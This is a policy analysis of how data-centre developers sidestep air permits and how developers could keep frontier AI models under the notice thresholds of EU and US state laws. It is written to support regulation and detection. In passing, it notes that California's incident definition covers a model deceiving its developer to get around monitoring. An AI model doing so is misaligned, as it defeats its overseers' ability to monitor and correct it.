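A developer can also split a plant by ownership. In Covington, Georgia, the data centre company ServerFarm applied for a minor permit for 37 diesel generators, and the power supplier VoltaGrid applied for a second minor permit for 33 gas generators next door. Local groups asked the state to treat both sets of generators as one facility needing a major permit (Rives 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*). Opponents of a $10 billion data centre in North Carolina made the same argument, but regulators there approved two separate permits on 28 August 2026.

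Regulators usually combine equipment that is on the same or adjacent land, belongs to the same industry and is under common control. Using a separate power company weakens the case for common control, even if that company sells all its electricity to the data centre. Developers may have ordinary reasons for this arrangement, since running a power plant is a specialised business.

The Georgia firms also went beyond avoidance and began installing generators without permits. ServerFarm had installed 36 of its 37, and VoltaGrid had begun installing its own. The state found out because its notice of the project, posted in November 2025, had led a local group to start watching the site. The group's president, Maurice Carter, took photographs, the state received aerial pictures, and in July 2026 the state ordered VoltaGrid to stop work. Besides letting the public comment, a notice can therefore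 help an authority catch a firm that builds before it has a permit.

### xAI's "temporary" turbines

xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, relied on how its turbines were classified rather than on keeping its power plants small. The first dispute was over whether turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, were "nonroad engines", a category for portable machines. According to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline, satellite images showed turbines there in June 2024, when the county had no air permit on file. The county later issued a permit, which survived a challenge in December 2025.

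xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. On that reading, a company could run a power station indefinitely without a permit by replacing each trailer after 11 months. The number of turbines at Southaven grew from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

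In January 2026 the EPA made clear that turbines of this kind need permits before they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups suing xAI. In March, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that more than a dozen unpermitted turbines were already running there.

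The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 over 27 turbines installed between August and December 2025. The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold. The Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and have the suit dismissed. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but did not let it end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

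On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that this did not bind the court. She also found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a summary of press reports.

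If Brown's reading is correct, the turbines needed a permit all along and xAI was not complying, though a regulator's letter supported its position. Even so, the turbines were treated as "temporary" for 15 months, longer than the 12 months the term was supposed to mean.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its owner needs a return of 10 per cent a year. Each idle day then costs about $2.7 million, some 22 times the maximum daily penalty for one violation. If a court counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, and waiting for a permit would be cheaper. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, just as the WARN Act's depended on whether courts counted working days or calendar days.

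### Federal proposals to loosen the rules

In May 2026 the EPA proposed to change what counts as beginning construction. Firms currently can't lay foundations or underground pipework for a polluting unit before they have the permit. The proposal would let them build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). The EPA says this gives firms flexibility and keeps health protections in place. More of a project could also be standing by the time the public comments on it, so firms could more easily follow Abilene's sequence without splitting the project.

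Another EPA proposal would end the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing minor permits. Public comments closed on 21 August. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, argued that Congress left this choice to the EPA and the states. Ohio supported the change and said it would let the state keep its 30-day comment period. A coalition of 193 local groups objected that communities already often learn of projects only after building has started. In states that dropped the requirement, firms that stayed below the major threshold would avoid public notice as well as the fuller review, giving them more reason to accept a cap or split a project. Under the proposal, Georgia would have had no federal duty to post the notice that led Carter's group to the Covington site.

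The EPA also issued guidance in July that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the grid. The programme requires continuous monitoring and reporting of emissions, according to Grist, an environmental news site. Several experts told Grist that such plants were never covered, so the guidance may change little in law. But it confirms that regulators will have less data to check whether an off-grid plant keeps to its cap.

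### From air permits to notices about models

Most of the companies in these cases, including Crusoe, Vantage, ServerFarm and VoltaGrid, build data centres or supply power and don't develop AI models. At Abilene, TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* names Crusoe Energy Systems as the applicant, and a separate TCEQ summary for the same site names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. OpenAI uses the data centre, but the permits are evidence about its suppliers' conduct. xAI is the exception, since it develops models and is being sued over the turbines.

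The Abilene turbines are only a partial parallel to model notification, which is mainly about telling a government. Texas officials knew about the turbines because the developers had to get permits from them, but the public was not told. A major air permit also brings pollution controls and possible objections, whereas a notice about a model might require little more than a form. If so, developers would have less to gain by avoiding it, and the problem would be smaller than these cases suggest. If the notice led to a long review before release, the incentive to avoid it would be much closer to the incentive to avoid a major air permit.

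Unpermitted generators are easier to detect than unreported AI models. Regulators can work out a generator's emissions from its specifications and running hours, and have done so for decades. Local residents and journalists used cameras, drones and thermal imaging to document the unpermitted generators in Georgia and the unpermitted turbines in Mississippi. Outsiders cannot photograph a training run, so an authority looking for an unreported model would have to rely far more on the developer's own records.

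## Which AI laws and agreements call for notice, and what sets each one off

Among the European and American laws on the most powerful models, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify an authority about a particular model, normally before release. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model and to tell the state about serious incidents afterwards. New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. The US federal government invites developers to share some models early, but they can decline.

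A report at release gives officials no time to respond before customers can use the model. The table therefore separates the duties by when they fall due. It groups the three states together because their laws largely share the same wording.

| Instrument and duty | Trigger | Threshold | When notice is due | To whom | Binding | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it | European Commission | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
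| New York and Illinois: company disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Beforehand, then every two years (New York) or every year (Illinois) | State agency | From 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| California, New York and Illinois: internal-use risk summaries | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State agency | Yes in California, from 1 January 2027 in the others | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, in the others |
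| California, New York and Illinois: transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | Before or at deployment | The public, on the developer's website | As above | As above, for developers with $500 million revenue |
| California, New York and Illinois: incident report | A critical safety incident | 10^26 FLOP | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (the others) | State agency | As above | As above, for developers with $500 million revenue |
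| Executive Order 14409: early access | Cyber capability | Classified | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | US federal government | No | None |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to Article 51, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A model counts as having these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider can show that it poses no systemic risk.

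The provider must then notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks from the moment the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Without that second trigger, notice would often arrive after training had begun. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second passes 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. But developers know the size of a run long before that because they have to reserve the computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, an extract from the Act's preamble, points out. A developer that reserves enough chips for a much larger run should therefore notify the Commission before training starts.

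Article 52 sets no waiting period. Firms planning a large US merger must notify the government and wait before completing it, but an AI provider that has notified the Commission can keep training the model and release it whenever it chooses. The notice only has to include information showing that the model meets the condition. Most of the work comes afterwards, because a provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

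A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still fall under these duties. The Commission can, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, designate a model as presenting systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to send a required notice. This works much like a call-in power, although the Commission can use it only on models it knows exist. A provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a provider's competitors can see whether its model is missing.

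The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules cover providers that place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. A company that trains a model and uses it only in its own research may therefore owe no notice, even if it knew from the start that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines on the scope of the obligations also cover how to count the compute.

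The fines are by far the largest in the table. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed that September, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the European Commission but not California.

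A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started. Its main duty is to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer can meet the duty with the system card, or safety document, that the big companies already publish with each model. The report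 adds little work for those companies, so they have little reason to avoid it.

Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This excludes internal use and access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the closest the law comes to advance notice, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, but the summary need not announce a release. The state's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts these summaries and reports of critical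 safety incidents but has no form for a planned release.

Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might have nothing to report until someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

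Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and billions from investors that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it does neither. The revenue threshold therefore matters at least as much as the compute threshold in determining whether a developer can be fined. Because the revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue, a large company can't get under it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

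California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend, so the Legislature would have to change the numbers.

The choice of publication over notice was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that acting early risks locking in bad policy while waiting leaves the public exposed, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise argues that mandated transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments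 are reasonable, but they concern learning about AI over several years. An official who wants to act on one dangerous model needs information sooner than either approach provides it.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

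New York's transparency report, internal-use summaries and definition of deployment match California's. Developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. They also have less freedom over the schedule for internal-use summaries, because the state's new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to anything other than every three months.

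New York adds one duty that applies in advance. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but doesn't have to list its models. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information or the model's ownership changes. A developer could file one statement in January 2027 and release four models by the end of 2028 without notifying the office before any of the releases.

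This is the kind of register that Colin Scott considers enough when a state wants to know who is active in a field. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make a missing company easy to spot. But the fine is only $1,000 a day, so a company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue at which the duty applies. New York could still ask for more information, because the Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It is uncertain whether that power covers notice before each release.

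Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such duties. The law has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the same maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. An earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires nearly the same company statement as New York's law but adds yearly renewal.

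Large developers in Illinois will also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the company statement requirement starts on 1 January 2027, and the requirements for audits and a published safety framework start on 1 January 2028. An auditor with access to unredacted material could notice that a company had released a model without a report or had miscounted its compute. California and New York have no routine way to detect either problem, although California protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report violations.

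The 10^26 threshold, the revenue test and the definition of deployment are practically identical in the three laws, so a developer that falls outside California's law will generally fall outside the other two. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. The second view is closer to the truth about what triggers the duties.

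### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the government then relied on agreements with individual companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the standards agency NIST access to major new models before and after release, but that other frontier developers were not part of these agreements.

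President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which have advanced cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify, using a classified testing process. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or clearance.

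The WARN Act requires employers to give at least 60 days' notice, whereas the order provides for at most 30 days, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The order's period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. If a developer planned to give the model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January, two months before public release.

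Agencies had until 1 August to write the framework. CBS News reported on 3 August that it was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), and the White House went through it with technology companies the next day. The White House still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, 2026) or by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so it was unclear which models it covers, who has access to the text and whether companies can also share their models with other governments.

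*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) is the best evidence of the policy's contents. It relies on three anonymous sources familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the top products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The final text may differ.

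If the report is right, the exemption covers the models that are hardest to control after release, since a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already copied. The likely reason for the exemption is that open models were not yet as capable as the best closed ones. But a capability threshold would already leave out less capable models, and unlike a blanket exemption, it would start to cover open models once they caught up.

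The Congressional Research Service (CRS) identifies three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Companies could still have good reasons to cooperate. The CRS also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a developer that knows this could happen may prefer to show the government its model early. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and that description will be accurate if companies believe they can't safely release a model without a review, whatever the order says about licences.

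### When each government would learn about one model

Suppose a California developer with $2 billion in revenue and some engineers in New York plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It intends to sell the model in Europe, and it follows every rule.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | What a government or the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Reserves the chips | The European Commission receives a notification by 15 February |
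| 1 March | Starts training | New York already has the company's statement, which need not mention the model |
| 1 June | Lets its own staff use the model | California and New York receive a risk summary within about three months |
| 1 August | Gives banks and utilities early access | The federal government may have had access since 2 July; the public report is due by 1 August |
| 1 September | Releases the model to everyone | Nothing further is due |

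The Commission learns about the model more than five months before any outside customer can use it. The state agencies might learn about it in the summer, but a developer could release a model before its next risk summary was due if it did so soon after its staff started using it. The public report is due on 1 August because the banks are third parties using the model to protect their own systems. If they were using it mainly to evaluate it, their early access wouldn't count as deployment and the report wouldn't be due until 1 September.

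If the developer decided not to sell the model in Europe, the public report would be the first notice of the model that any law guaranteed. The federal government would have early access only if the model passed the classified threshold and the developer chose to share it.

European notice can also come after a model's release. If a developer released a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and further training later took it past 10^25, the notification would be due while customers were already using the model.

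### Proposals for earlier or broader notice

Several proposals would give the US government more information or power, but none has become law. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would choose the models covered. Because the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents, a developer that found a dangerous capability during testing might have to report it before release. An earlier bill, H.R. 6356, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

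Anthropic, which would have to comply with any such law, has given lawmakers its own draft. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, the government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the loss of human control. The states use the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but only to tell developers what to assess, and they have no power to stop a release. A power to block releases would do little without some form of advance notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since also proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

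Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The requirement would cover work inside the company, including work that a duty triggered by a model's release would not cover.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moran's bill, H.R. 6356 and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will lapse if they haven't passed by then, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

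## Triggers based on training compute

Under the AI Act and the three state laws, developers count their own training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), governments have relied on developers' figures under the EU and US rules and have built no independent technical check. A developer near the threshold therefore has a strong interest in which operations it must include.

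### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using compute as a trigger. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. Compute also costs money, so a duty triggered by it falls on the richest developers. Finally, compute tracks capability, since models trained with more of it generally make smaller errors when predicting the next word of a text, a regularity known as a scaling law.

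In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that it found the alternatives to training compute impractical because nobody could write a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy.

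The number is less exact than a headcount. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips $N$, their peak speed $H$, the length of training $L$ and the share of peak speed they achieve $U$:

$$C = N \times H \times L \times U.$$

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If they achieve 38 per cent, it is 9.9 × 10^25, and the model falls below the American threshold. Language model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent, so a forecast made before training can easily be wrong by more than two percentage points.

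The other method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer whose model size implies 8 × 10^25 operations and whose chip records imply 1.12 × 10^26 could defend either figure unless the rule specifies which to use. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the product. In this example the mean is about 9.5 × 10^25, just under a 10^26 threshold.

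### What goes into the total

Which stages of work the developer counts makes a larger difference. Suppose it trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 4 × 10^25 for further training to improve the model's reasoning. The model is below the 10^26 threshold if only the base run counts, but above it, at 1.1 × 10^26, if both stages count. The same is true for a developer that uses 9.5 × 10^25 for its base run and 10^25 for later training, since the total is 1.05 × 10^26.

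| Counting rule | 7 × 10^25, then 4 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25, then 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base run only | Below | Below |
| All training, as in SB 53 | Above | Above |
| Later training counts only if the base run already passed 10^26, as in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Below | Below |
| Later training counts only if it exceeds 15% of the base run | Above | Below |

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. This determines the total, but not when the developer should have known it. If the first developer budgeted only for the base run and approved the later training in June, it would pass 10^26 three quarters of the way through the second stage. Whether it had always planned that stage is the same kind of question as whether Abilene's developers had always planned 51 turbines.

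Some of the computing in a training run doesn't adjust the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because they include any operation that directly changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They would leave out abandoned experiments, which add to a company's general knowledge rather than to one model.

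The same test leaves out most synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, because a developer could reuse it for a different model. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind estimated that generating data for one model, phi-4, took about 25 per cent of its pre-training budget. A developer that uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for training and a quarter as many again to generate data would have to notify the Commission under the preamble's definition, but not under the study's.

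One of the study's recommendations would make splitting easier. Developers can build a large model by combining smaller, separately trained "expert" models. If each of ten experts took 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, instead of the total, 10^26. They reason that combining models mostly gathers existing abilities rather than creating new ones. They accept that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if anyone does.

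### More capability from less counted compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed SB 1047 as they stood at the end of 2024. It describes four techniques a developer could use to get a more capable model while keeping its counted compute below the threshold, and proposes a correction for each.

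Fine-tuning is the simplest way to avoid a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer could have kept its base run below that and done the rest of the training as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one round or several added together. They did not want to count all of it because the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama, and most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

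The 15 per cent comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$. Measurements of that error vary by about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent to be statistically reliable. The increase in compute that achieves this is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144,$$

or 14.4 per cent, which they rounded up.

This formula assumes more training of the same kind, but a different kind of later training can improve a model far more for the same compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had probably received extra reasoning training using less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on a hard mathematics test. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, and some of the gain came from running o1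 for longer on each question. If Epoch's guess is about right, the 15 per cent rule would not have covered one of the most important improvements of its time. The rule suits a small company adapting someone else's model much better than a leading developer continuing to train its own.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that under their rule a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training would reach the American threshold only after another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, more than five times the compute of the original run.

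Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by reusing an existing model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Related methods from reinforcement learning use trained models to speed up the training of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold. They propose covering any student whose teacher passed the threshold and, separately, dividing the threshold by ten for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe.

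The rule about teachers is easier to defend than the lower threshold because it needs no estimate of how much compute distillation saves, though the authority has to know that the teacher exists. A factor of ten is the top of the range for that saving. In one plotted experiment, the best distilled models saved 60 per cent, or a factor of 2.5. At that rate, a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs like an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25, yet the lower threshold would cover it as if it matched a model trained with more than 10^26.

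Developers mostly distil models for commercial reasons, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. An authority that saw only a distilled model below the compute threshold could not tell whether the developer had distilled it for commercial reasons or to avoid giving notice.

Model expansion enlarges a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters, which learn faster because the rest of the model already works. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20 to 76 per cent, depending on the method. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest saving. If a law doesn't add up the compute from each stage, a firm could also stay under 10^26 by splitting training into a first run of 6 × 10^25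 and an expansion run of the same size.

The last technique is to shift computing from training to inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a request. A model can produce many attempts and keep the best, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual can match the effect of about 100 times more training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can match 1,000 to 10,000 times more. They propose converting the extra inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per word fragment. If its developer ran it at 10^14, or 1,000 times more, it would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

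They see two difficulties. Heavy inference makes every request expensive, which limits its appeal as a way around the law, and regulators would have to watch hundreds of small models. It would also be hard to build a notice duty on this correction, because customers can often choose how long a model runs on each request, so a model could cross the threshold months after release when a customer changes a setting.

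### What the law has closed since

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the AI Act already counted "cumulative" compute, and its preamble names fine-tuning. California's SB 53 and the matching laws in New York and Illinois have since closed the fine-tuning gap, but most of the other gaps remain.

| What the developer does | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model further | Counts | Counts |
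| Generates synthetic data | Counts, according to the preamble | Not mentioned |
| Trains a teacher model | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
| Expands a smaller model | Both stages probably count, with no adjustment for savings | Both stages count, with no adjustment for savings |
| Uses more inference | Does not count | Does not count |

SB 53 does apply to an unreleased teacher in another way. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP for internal use, then sells a student trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher makes the company a large frontier developer, so it has to send California summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks of internal use. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report. Officials might learn that a powerful model exists without learning that a product based on it is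 going on sale.

The Commission's guidelines generally presume that a firm modifying another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25. A firm that adds 8 × 10^24 stays below it, and so does a second firm that then adds another 8 × 10^24, although the two changes together use more than half as much compute as the original training run. The Commission judges significant changes case by case, so it could treat the two as one, particularly if the firms were related.

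The guidelines also leave some room for relabelling. They treat a language-generating model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A developer might describe a broad model as narrow, but the label alone wouldn't exempt it, because the exception depends on what the model can do. The Commission can also treat a capable model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

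### Splitting a run across cloud companies

A developer that rents its chips could train a model partway with one cloud company, save the weights and continue with another. Where the law counts cumulative compute, the developer would still have the same duty to notify, and staying silent would violate it. The split would only hide the run from an authority that relies on cloud companies to report large customers, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reports on large transactions.

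*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep the records that would expose compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turned the idea into a two-step procedure.

In the first step, the cloud company measures each job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. Each measure has a set limit. A job that exceeds all three limits is classed as "training", and a job that exceeds one or two is classed as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the company can still detect the pieces of a divided run.

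The second step adds up all of one customer's jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed passes a limit, an inspector examines the jobs more closely. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 divided among four cloud companies would appear as four jobs of 3 × 10^25 and be flagged when they are added together.

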